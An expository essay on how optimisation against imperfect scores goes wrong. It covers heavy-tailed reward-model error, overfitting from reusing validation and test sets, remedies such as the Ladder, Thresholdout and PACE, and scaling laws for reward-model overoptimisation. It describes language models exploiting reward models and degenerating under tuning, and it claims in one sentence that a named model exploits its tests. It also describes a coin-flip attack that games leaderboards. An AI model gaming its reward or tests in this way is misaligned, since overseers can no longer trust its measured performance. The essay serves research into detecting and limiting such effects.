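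The second tuned model answers as before 9,999 times out of 10,000, so its average goal value barely changes, provided the goal is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, though the name is a little misleading because the goal value ends up no better than the original model's, but not necessarily worse. A rule that stops when gains become small would help no more here than it did with the newsletter's alarming subject line.

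The proof shows only that such models exist. With an ordinary penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would grow together, in which case the goal might still improve. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. Suppose a model can vary the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme each exploit is. Once the average score is large, the model can make its exploits more extreme and still meet the target by lowering quality, which reduces the score far less than exploiting less often would.

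If the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, weakening the penalty lets the goal grow without limit. Later guarantees for KL-penalised learning, such as those in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), still assume light-tailed noise.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that, as the bar for selection rises, the expected goal returns to its unselected average if the error is independent of the goal, heavy-tailed and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations for a log-normal error, which is heavy-tailed, seemed to show the goal rising, falling and then rising again to a new high. They warn that the numbers may be unreliable, and Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies that any second rise would eventually disappear.

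### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. The scores include both the goal and the error, but heavy-tailed errors would normally have made the scores heavy-tailed too.

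Since random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. The chat model was so unlikely to produce the best sequence they found that using it 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, though a stronger search might have found something worse.

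It doesn't show that the models are safe to optimise. Other researchers had already seen true quality fall when they tuned language models against small reward models, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, because whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make the answer worse.

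Training can also make the tail heavier. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary outputs. They then trained a language model to attack one such reward model with strings of tokens that need not make sense. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, which a measurement taken before training would have missed. The attacked model's score kept rising, while the score from a second reward model, used as a stand-in for the goal, rose and then fell.

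In another experiment, they made the scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the sign. This never changes which of two outputs scores higher. Under the KL penalty, the stand-in for the goal now rose at first, then collapsed while the score kept rising. It was much more stable under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which punishes large increases in the probability of particular outputs more severely than KL does.

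The same transformation would not change which candidate scores highest, because it preserves the ranking, but it would change the size of every gain. In a selection loop that keeps the top-scoring candidate, the size of the gains therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale, and so does any threshold set on them.

### Scores with an upper limit

A score with a maximum cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and limiting the score prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But limiting it can also cause harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with a limited reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

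A limit does not prevent over-optimisation either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with three possible outputs. The first has an acceptability of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, the second has an acceptability of 0.6 and a score of 0.48, and each has probability 0.49. The third has probability 0.02, the lowest acceptability, 0.4, and the highest score, 0.64. Drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score gives an expected acceptability of 0.74 for one draw, 0.84 for four and 0.47 for a hundred.

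The expected score rises from 0.55 to 0.61 over the first four draws, but by only another 0.02 over the next 96. A rule that stopped when gains became small would protect the goal fairly well here, because the bad output scores only slightly more than the best one. If the bad output scored 1 and the other scores were unchanged, the goal would fall in exactly the same way, but the later gains in score would be much larger.

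Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found the same pattern in real tests. In *Best-of-Tails*, they scaled reward-model scores to between 0 and 1 and kept the highest-scoring of up to 1,024 answers to each mathematics or multiple-choice question. As the number of answers grew, accuracy typically rose and then fell, while the score kept rising. They also estimated the shape of the upper tail of the scores for each of 500 prompts, and the estimates varied widely. They warn that estimates from fewer than 50 answers can be very noisy. They call a tail "heavy" if many answers score close to the maximum, which differs from the meaning used above.

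Even a good estimate of the score's tail doesn't show how much of that tail is error. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that choosing from more answers can keep helping when scores are heavy-tailed, as long as the correct answers have the dominant tail. Its proposed stopping rule, based on the tails instead of the gains, reduced the damage on datasets where larger samples had been harmful. *Whether or Where?* (2026) presents a tail diagnostic as an audit to run before deployment, which requires independent verification of the true answers.

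The harmful part of the tail may also lie far beyond anything a developer has sampled. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the goal and the error both follow power laws and the error has the thicker tail, but the strong effect appears only when selection is as strict as about one candidate in four million.

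## Repeated tuning against the same test data

A score can mislead even without these faults. Suppose M is accuracy on questions picked at random from those a system will face in use, nobody tampers with it, and its errors have light tails. Each candidate's score is then right on average, but the highest of many scores is too high on average, because the loop chose that candidate partly for its luck with these particular questions.

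### The best of 40 equal candidates

Suppose a developer tests 40 versions of a question-answering program on the same 200 validation questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 80 per cent. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a version's score and its true accuracy, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 points. The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard errors above the mean, so the best score should be near 86 per cent, although users would see no improvement in accuracy.

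| Questions in the validation set | Standard error | Expected best of 40 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.3 points | 92% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 81% |

This is regressional Goodhart with no variation in the goal, so the loop wastes effort but does no harm, though it can do harm if it starts from a version that is better than the alternatives. Suppose the current version has a true accuracy of 80 per cent and also scores 80, and 40 alternatives each have a true accuracy of 78. Each alternative has a 22 per cent chance of scoring above 80, so if the errors are independent, the loop will almost certainly adopt one of them. True accuracy then falls by two points, while the best score rises to about 84.

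The gains shrink as more versions are tested. If 40 equally good versions are tested on the same 200 questions, the best score should reach about 84 per cent after 10 versions and 86 per cent after all 40. A rule that stops tuning when gains fall below a threshold would probably take effect at some point, but most of the inflation in the score comes early.

All these figures assume independent errors, whereas in practice every version answers the same questions. If the set happens to be easy, all the scores rise together, and no version gains an advantage from that. Only the questions on which versions differ can produce a lucky winner. If any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it and the best score should be about 83 per cent. (All the scores may still be a couple of points too high or too low, depending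 on the questions.)

Different models' errors are often strongly correlated. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, examined a Kaggle machine-learning competition and concluded that the best entries were wrong on roughly the same examples. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues more generally that similarity between models reduces the harm from reusing a test set.

### Why feedback makes it worse

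If the developer fixes the list of candidates in advance, the largest error in their scores grows surprisingly slowly as the list gets longer. The probability that any of k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × e^(−2ε²n), where n is the number of questions. With 200 questions, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that 40 scores are all within 14 percentage points of their true values. For 4,000 scores, the margin is 17 points.

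Each score in a tuning loop influences which candidate the loop tries next, so the candidates aren't fixed in advance. The bound therefore has to cover every candidate the loop might have tried. A 200-question test has 201 possible scores, so there could be 201 different second candidates, 40,401 third candidates and about 10⁹⁰ fortieth candidates. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the resulting problem adaptive overfitting.

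Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits this feedback and needs no knowledge of the subject. If the 200 questions are true-or-false and someone submits 400 answer sheets filled in by coin flips, the best sheet should score about 60 per cent. The attacker then throws away the sheets that scored below half and answers each question by a majority vote of the rest. Each remaining sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. The combined sheet should score about 78 per cent on the 200 questions, but only 50 per cent on new ones. The inflation from this attack grows with √(k/n), while for a fixed list it grows only with √(log k / n).

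An honest analyst can make the same mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples for checking results. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could truly do better than 50 per cent. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a simple classifier. Its accuracy was above 63 per cent on both sets. The holdout result was misleading because the analyst had already used the holdout set to choose the attributes.

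### The reusable holdout

Fresh data would solve the problem, and *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets for a series of contests, so that the test set used in each round can become a validation set afterwards. But labelled data is often scarce. Dwork and colleagues instead limit what the analyst can learn from a single holdout set. In their method, Thresholdout, the analyst may study the training data freely but can access the holdout set only through a program.

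1. The data's owner chooses a tolerance T, such as 4 points, a noise level and a budget B.
2. The analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy. The program calculates it on both the training set and the holdout set.
3. If the two differ by less than T, give or take some random noise, the program returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the model has probably over-fitted the training data. The program returns the holdout average with random noise added, and takes one off the budget.
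5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single holdout example, a property known as differential privacy, so an analyst can't tune a model to the quirks of individual examples. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of over-fitted questions allowed grows more slowly than the square of that size.

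The proof's constants require far too much data for everyday use. To answer 1,000 questions to within 5 points, with 95 per cent confidence and a budget of ten, the theorem would require nearly 70 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63 per cent. When they made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier. Thresholdout responds only to the gap between results on two sets of data, not to gains, so it could be useful in a loop whose score is still rising quickly.

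### The Ladder and its minimum gain

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, uses a minimum gain. They designed it for competition leaderboards, but it would suit any loop that keeps the best candidate so far. The organiser fixes a margin, η, and compares each new candidate's accuracy on the hidden data with the best accuracy reported so far. If the new accuracy is higher by more than η, the Ladder reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old number. With a margin of 5 points and a reported best of 80 per cent, the Ladder reports 80 for a candidate that scores 84, and 85 for one that scores 86.

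Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent and each new report raises it by at least η, so there can be only about 1/η new reports, or 20 in this case, however many candidates arrive. In every other round, the participant hears a number he already knew. The whole exchange can therefore be reconstructed from a list of the new reports and the rounds they came in. For 10,000 rounds, that list takes at most about 430 bits, while listing the exact score on 200 questions for every round could take 76,500. Fewer bits mean fewer possible exchanges, and so fewer candidates that the participant could have been led to try, which makes the bound for a fixed list useful again.

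Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable margin, the reported best stays close to the true accuracy of the best candidate so far. With high probability, the largest error over k submissions is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). No method can do better than the order of √(log k / n). A wider margin leaks less information but makes the reports coarser.

The guarantee holds against any strategy, but it is weak for small validation sets. For 10,000 rounds with a margin of 5 points, the theorem requires about 15,000 questions to keep the error below 15 points with 95 per cent confidence. It also assumes that each participant has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

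A second version of the Ladder sets its own margin, at one standard error of the difference between the new candidate and the previous best on the same questions. For two unrelated candidates with 80 per cent accuracy on 200 questions, the margin is 4 points. If they disagree on only 20 of the questions, it is about 2.2 points. Blum and Hardt call this test heuristic because it does not account for the feedback or the number of comparisons. This version held up well against their coin-flip attack. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, its ranking was very close to Kaggle's own, but little over-fitting had occurred in that contest.

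The Ladder's margin resembles the gain threshold of a stopping rule, but it limits the information the loop gets from the validation set rather than halting the loop. Small improvements still count once they add up to more than the margin. A developer who makes three real improvements of 2 points each, building on each one even though the leaderboard score hasn't changed, should clear a 5-point margin with the third.

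### Image classifiers and Kaggle competitions

By the late 2010s, researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same public test sets for almost a decade, and many suspected that much of the apparent progress was adaptive over-fitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for two standard collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They gathered 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

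Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, though the drop alone would be consistent with overfitting through repeated tuning. On the original ImageNet images, AlexNet, an early neural network, scored 56.5 per cent and the best model scored 82.9. On the new images they scored 44.0 and 72.2, so the later model's lead grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the models, each extra point on the original test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

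The later models had been tuned more times on the old images. If their gains had been specific to those images, their lead should have shrunk on new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by choosing only the easiest candidate images.

In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues also studied about a hundred Kaggle competitions. Kaggle scores entries on a public leaderboard during a contest and on separate, private data at the end, so the two scores can be compared. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), they found little evidence of substantial over-fitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the public leaderboards predicted the private rankings remarkably well, even with thousands of teams.

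One plausible reason is that test sets in machine learning usually have at least ten thousand examples, and with that many, the best of 40 equally good candidates would gain less than one point by luck. Another is that the competing models tend to make the same mistakes. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who use the test data only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand. These reasons offer little reassurance about a program that tunes itself hundreds of times against a few dozen examples.

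### Measurements since 2025

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for over-fitting in the search for hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the size of a model. Programs often choose these settings by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the best validation score. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the published records of seven large studies that gave both validation and test results for every combination.

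They measured how much of each run's improvement on the test data was later lost. Suppose the first combination has a test error of 20 per cent, a later one has 15 per cent and the final one has 17 per cent. The run has lost 2 of the 5 percentage points it gained, a relative loss of 0.4. A value above 1 means that the final combination has a higher test error than the first.

Among runs in which test performance improved at some point by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 60 per cent lost none of their improvement, and 70 per cent lost less than a tenth of it. About 10 per cent ended up worse than they began. One study showed almost no loss, while in two others more than half the runs lost something and over 15 per cent ended up worse than they began. These percentages exclude the 38.5 per cent of all runs that never improved by more than 0.001, though tuning may have harmed some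 of those too.

Schneider and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Schröder and others, which separated the effect of luck in the final selection from the effect of a search that adapts to earlier scores. On 64 datasets, larger validation sets reduced the effect of luck, but the effect of adaptation could persist. The adaptive search still did slightly better on test data than random search, despite over-fitting more.

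### Testing each edit of a self-editing agent

Some AI agents now rewrite their own instructions in a loop, and usually keep an edit if it raises the score on a small validation set. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, argues that this rule amounts to running hundreds of uncorrected significance tests on the same data. PACE replaces it with a sequential test, one that remains valid however often someone looks at the results. (A sequential test could also decide when to halt the whole loop, but PACE judges only single edits.)

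The test works like a series of bets. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the new version starts with a wealth of 1. Its wealth grows by half on each question that only the new version gets right, halves on each question that only the old version gets right, and otherwise stays the same. The loop accepts the edit as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the questions run out first.

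If the edit is no improvement, these bets are at best fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. Eight wins without a loss are enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With two losses, it takes eleven wins.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A second model proposed edits to their instructions, and the loop tested each edit on 40 school mathematics problems. In one experiment, no substantial improvement was available, and the models' answers varied randomly. The table gives averages over three runs. An accepted edit counts as false if it did not raise accuracy on 120 fresh problems.

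| Model size (parameters) | Edits accepted by the usual rule | Share false | Change in true accuracy | Edits accepted by PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The loop was plainly responding to noise, but the evidence that this did harm is weaker. The middle model's decline varied so much between runs that it could easily be due to chance, and the largest model did not decline.

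In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal would bring a large improvement. In every run, PACE accepted only the edit that removed it, while 30 to 42 per cent of the edits the usual rule accepted were false. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE. When the available improvement was only about 18 points, PACE gained 14 of them on average and the usual rule gained all 18.

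PACE therefore risks false rejections. If the loop uses each of the 40 problems once, an edit has to correct at least eight of the old version's mistakes to be accepted. An agent that could improve only by many small steps might reject every one of them. A developer who saw the resulting plateau might think there was nothing left to gain.

The limit of one in 20 also applies to each edit separately, so a hundred useless edits could produce up to five false acceptances on average. More seriously, the proof requires each problem to be a fair test of the new edit. If earlier results on the same 40 problems helped to shape that edit, they are no longer a fair test of it, which is the difficulty Dwork and colleagues set out to solve. ZayxShawn treats this as a matter for experiment, and the experiments cover only one family of small models.

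### Gains that survive on held-out tasks

Some gains in such a loop are real. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (Nguyen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent's harness, the text that tells a language model how to act in its environment. The paper divides the harness into four parts: the agent's role, its strategy, the format of its actions, and rules for checking and correcting itself. An optimiser then rewrote these parts for a fixed 7-billion-parameter model that carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

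Nguyen and colleagues measured the results on 134 tasks that the optimiser had never used. Rewriting only the self-correction rules raised the success rate from 64.2 to 76.1 per cent, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.0046). Rewriting any other part alone made no significant difference. The useful rules were ordinary, such as not repeating an action that had no effect and opening a closed container before taking something out. Rules like these are likely to help with new tasks because they correct a weakness that isn't specific to the validation tasks.

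The size of the gain is less certain. With twice as many trial attempts, the same approach gained only 8.2 points (p = 0.0725), and in a third set of runs it gained 5.2. Neither gain was statistically significant. The original harness scored 64.2 per cent in one set of runs and 67.2 in another. The 11.9-point gain was also the largest of four measured on the same test tasks, though it remains significant after a correction for four comparisons.

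Nguyen and colleagues take the small or negative gaps between validation and test scores as a sign that the optimiser had not over-fitted. These gaps are weak evidence because they chose between candidates using only about ten validation tasks, so a single success changes the validation score by about ten points.

The optimiser also stalled when large gains were still possible. Nguyen and colleagues divided 64 trial attempts equally among the four parts, but 16 attempts per part were too few for the optimiser to accept even one change, so all four parts stayed empty. A stopping rule would have ended the search because there was no gain, although 32 attempts spent only on the self-correction rules had produced the 11.9-point improvement.

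## Rise and fall of the true score when models are tuned to a learned reward

A larger test set reduces random error in a score, but it can't correct systematic error. Reward models, which predict what people prefer, can have systematic errors. If the better answers in the training data were usually the longer ones, a reward model may always score longer answers higher, and tuning will then produce answers that are too long.

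Developers tune language models against reward models in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged language model generates n answers to each question and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so a larger n means more optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning updates the language model itself, usually over hundreds of steps or more.

Both methods move the outputs away from those of the original model, and KL divergence measures how far. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

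### A gold model in place of human judges

Finding out when the true score starts to fall would require people to judge many answers at every level of optimisation pressure, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then tuned a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, using each smaller reward model as the proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

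On average, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement in the average gold score over the untuned model, in standard deviations of the gold score. Roughly, α sets how fast the score improves at first and β how quickly that improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying various forms, so the formulas describe the data without explaining it. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it by running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right at the start, where its slope is infinite.

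Results for single questions are much less regular than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one of the small proxies picked "A sponge" from 10 answers. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) and a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48).

If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, as in the basketball coach's model, the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall, and the β term, to extremal Goodhart, because tuning produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They thought their models were too weak to exploit the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. That warning matters more now that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol exploit the tests they are given.

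### Where the curves peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the peak score, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.)

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. For large n the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so at the peak log n is about 5 and n is about 148. The gold score doesn't fall back to zero until d = 4, when n is about 24 million.

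For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gold score at that point is βd. With the same illustrative values, the peak is at d = 20. The two methods have different fitted values of α and β, so this doesn't mean that reinforcement learning can safely go ten times as far as best-of-n. Its peak is also harder to predict, because it depends exponentially on α/β. Raising β from 0.25 to 0.3 would move the best-of-n peak from 2 to 1.7 and the reinforcement-learning peak from 20 to 10.

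### How fast the proxy was still rising

A gain threshold can protect the gold score only if the proxy's gains become small near the gold peak. Gao and colleagues don't give the proxy's slope there, and they couldn't find a formula that fitted the proxy scores satisfactorily. But they report that the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, with only a slight bend in the best-of-n curve, and that its fitted β was much lower than the gold score's. So the proxy was still rising at a fairly steady rate per unit of distance when the gold score stopped rising.

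In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. These two findings imply that the proxy score rose by about the same amount per step before and after the gold score peaked. A stopping threshold below that amount would never have halted the run, and a higher one would probably have halted it far too early.

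In best-of-n sampling, the gains shrink only because exceptional answers are rare, as with the coach's candidates. The table assumes that the proxy score equals d and each round uses four times as many answers as the last. It compares two possible gold scores, both with α = 1.

| Answers per question (n) | Proxy score (d) | Gain in proxy | Gold score if β = 0.25 | Gold score if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
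| 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.46 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| 1,024 | 2.44 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.84 |
| 4,096 | 2.71 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 1.97 |
| 16,384 | 2.95 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| 65,536 | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 2.17 |

A gain threshold of 0.4 halts the loop at n = 256. This is almost exactly at the peak if β is 0.25, but a false stop if β is 0.1, because the gold score would have risen another 29 per cent by the last row of the table. A threshold of 0.2 doesn't halt the loop until about a million answers, when the gold score has fallen to 0.37 if β is 0.25.

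The gain per round also depends on how many answers each round adds. If the loop added one answer at a time, the expected gain would drop below 0.02 at the 18th answer, long before either peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a lower β with both methods, so over-optimisation set in more slowly. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes through the same data made no difference to the gold score, while one pass through four times as much data helped substantially.

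A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from tuning than the 1.2-billion-parameter model, presumably because it started out better, but the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for similar amounts of improvement and over-optimisation, so a KL limit that works for one method can't be carried over to the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak.

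They also tried adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. At any given KL divergence, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. It only made the run settle at a smaller divergence, which they compare to early stopping. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Early stopping in this sense means stopping at a particular KL divergence, which isn't the same as stopping when gains become small. Gains in a penalised run also become small eventually, but the strength of the penalty largely determines where this happens, which could be before or after the gold score peaks.

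Another option is to replace the reward model partway through with one trained on fresh feedback. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run of total distance d between k successive reward models adds βd log k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances add up. Under this formula, going from one reward model to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller improvements each time.

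### How far a given amount of data allows tuning to go

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their mathematical model, the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, and a reward model learns about them from M comparisons. They prove that two things limit the improvement in gold score, measured in standard deviations.

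The KL divergence from the original model, K, limits the improvement to √(2K), because a model that stays close to the original can't become much better than it. The data also limits the improvement, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others. This second limit is √(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the original model can't raise the overall limit.

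This would let a developer set a stopping point before tuning begins, without looking at any gains. The difficulty is that the stopping point depends on p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well preferences carry over between questions. With 300,000 comparisons, the stopping point for best-of-n would be about 1,600 answers if p were 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p were 1.

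Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, choosing from up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, as the theory predicts. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence for the exact formula comes mainly from the larger ones. The best-trained proxies might have reached their true peaks beyond the limit of 8,192 answers.

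The theory explains why the gold score levels off but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the comparisons, so its expected score always equals the expected gold score. For the gold score to fall, the reward model must estimate it less accurately than the data allow, as real reward models do.

### Is a gold model good enough?

The main objection to all these results is that the gold score is not what people ultimately care about. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. Their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that any conclusion about deployed systems drawn from these results has the same weakness.

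From 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy picked one describing a pothole as a weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than "A sponge", which most people would surely prefer.

The direction of the error is also unclear. The gold model and the proxies in the 2022 experiment all had the same architecture and may have shared some faults. If so, tuning could have exploited those faults without lowering the gold score, and human judges might have noticed a decline sooner.

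Aouad and colleagues answer part of the objection. Their gold model came from a different family than their proxies, and the pattern persisted even when they added enough noise that about a third of the labels differed from what the gold scores implied. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted methods that tune a language model directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. But their true score was how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers, so it still came from a model. A curve quadratic in d, like the one for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the choice of formula is less settled than it may seem. The choice matters when extrapolating, because the two formulas can put the peak in very different places.

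A better reply would use a goal that a computer can check without relying on any model. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) did this with computer programs. In its smallest experiment, each task had a hidden program made of four simple arithmetic operations. A candidate program's true score was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. The proxy was a simple statistical model that scored a program by which operations it contained, without running it.

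When Reddy M and Karmakar chose the best of n candidates by running them, the true score rose steadily from 0.079 to 0.831 at n = 2,048. When they chose by proxy score instead, the proxy score rose throughout, but the true score peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.104 at n = 2,048. They write that pressure "inverts" a faulty verifier. That is a little strong, since the true score lost most of its improvement but stayed above its starting value.

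They then repeated the experiment with about ten billion possible programs. The weak proxy's true score did not collapse again, although they had recorded beforehand that they expected it to. It was 0.191 at n = 256 and 0.184 at n = 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. With a stronger proxy, the true score rose from 0.056 to 0.357, although by the end the proxy achieved only 59 per cent of what running the programs would have. In a further test, language models judged real Python code without running it. The weaker judge's share of the possible score fell as n rose from 2 to 32. The stronger judge's share also fell, but the decline was not statistically significant.

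A rise and fall is therefore one of several possible outcomes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues that identifies others, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The 2026 paper also gives a case in which a faulty proxy does no harm. If the proxy is too high by the same amount for every answer, it still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing from more of them can't systematically lower the true score.

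### Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model

Reddy M and Karmakar also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to write Python, in four runs that differed only in the reward. The true score was how well the code did on real tests. In the first run, the reward model stayed fixed. In the next two, they retrained it every 25 steps on a tenth of the recent answers, labelled either by a language model or by running the code. The last run used the test results as the reward.

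| Reward | Highest true score | Final true score | Final proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.617 | 0.063 | 0.615 |
| Retrained on a language model's labels | 0.635 | 0.288 | 0.530 |
| Retrained on test results | 0.665 | 0.397 | 0.528 |
| Test results themselves | 0.687 | 0.460 | 0.460 |

With the fixed reward model, the proxy score rose from 0.442 to 0.615 while the true score fell 90 per cent from its peak. The language model ended up writing useless fragments about 17 tokens long.

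The last row is a reason for caution. In that run the proxy and the goal were the same, so the proxy could not be over-optimised, yet the true score still finished a third below its highest value. Some of the fall in the other runs may have the same cause. One likely contributor is that the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Reddy M and Karmakar had earlier realised that, for this reason, one of their own tests would find a "decline" even in a curve that was still rising. The final scores are a safer comparison, and the gap between 0.063 and 0.460 is still very large. All four results come from a single random seed.

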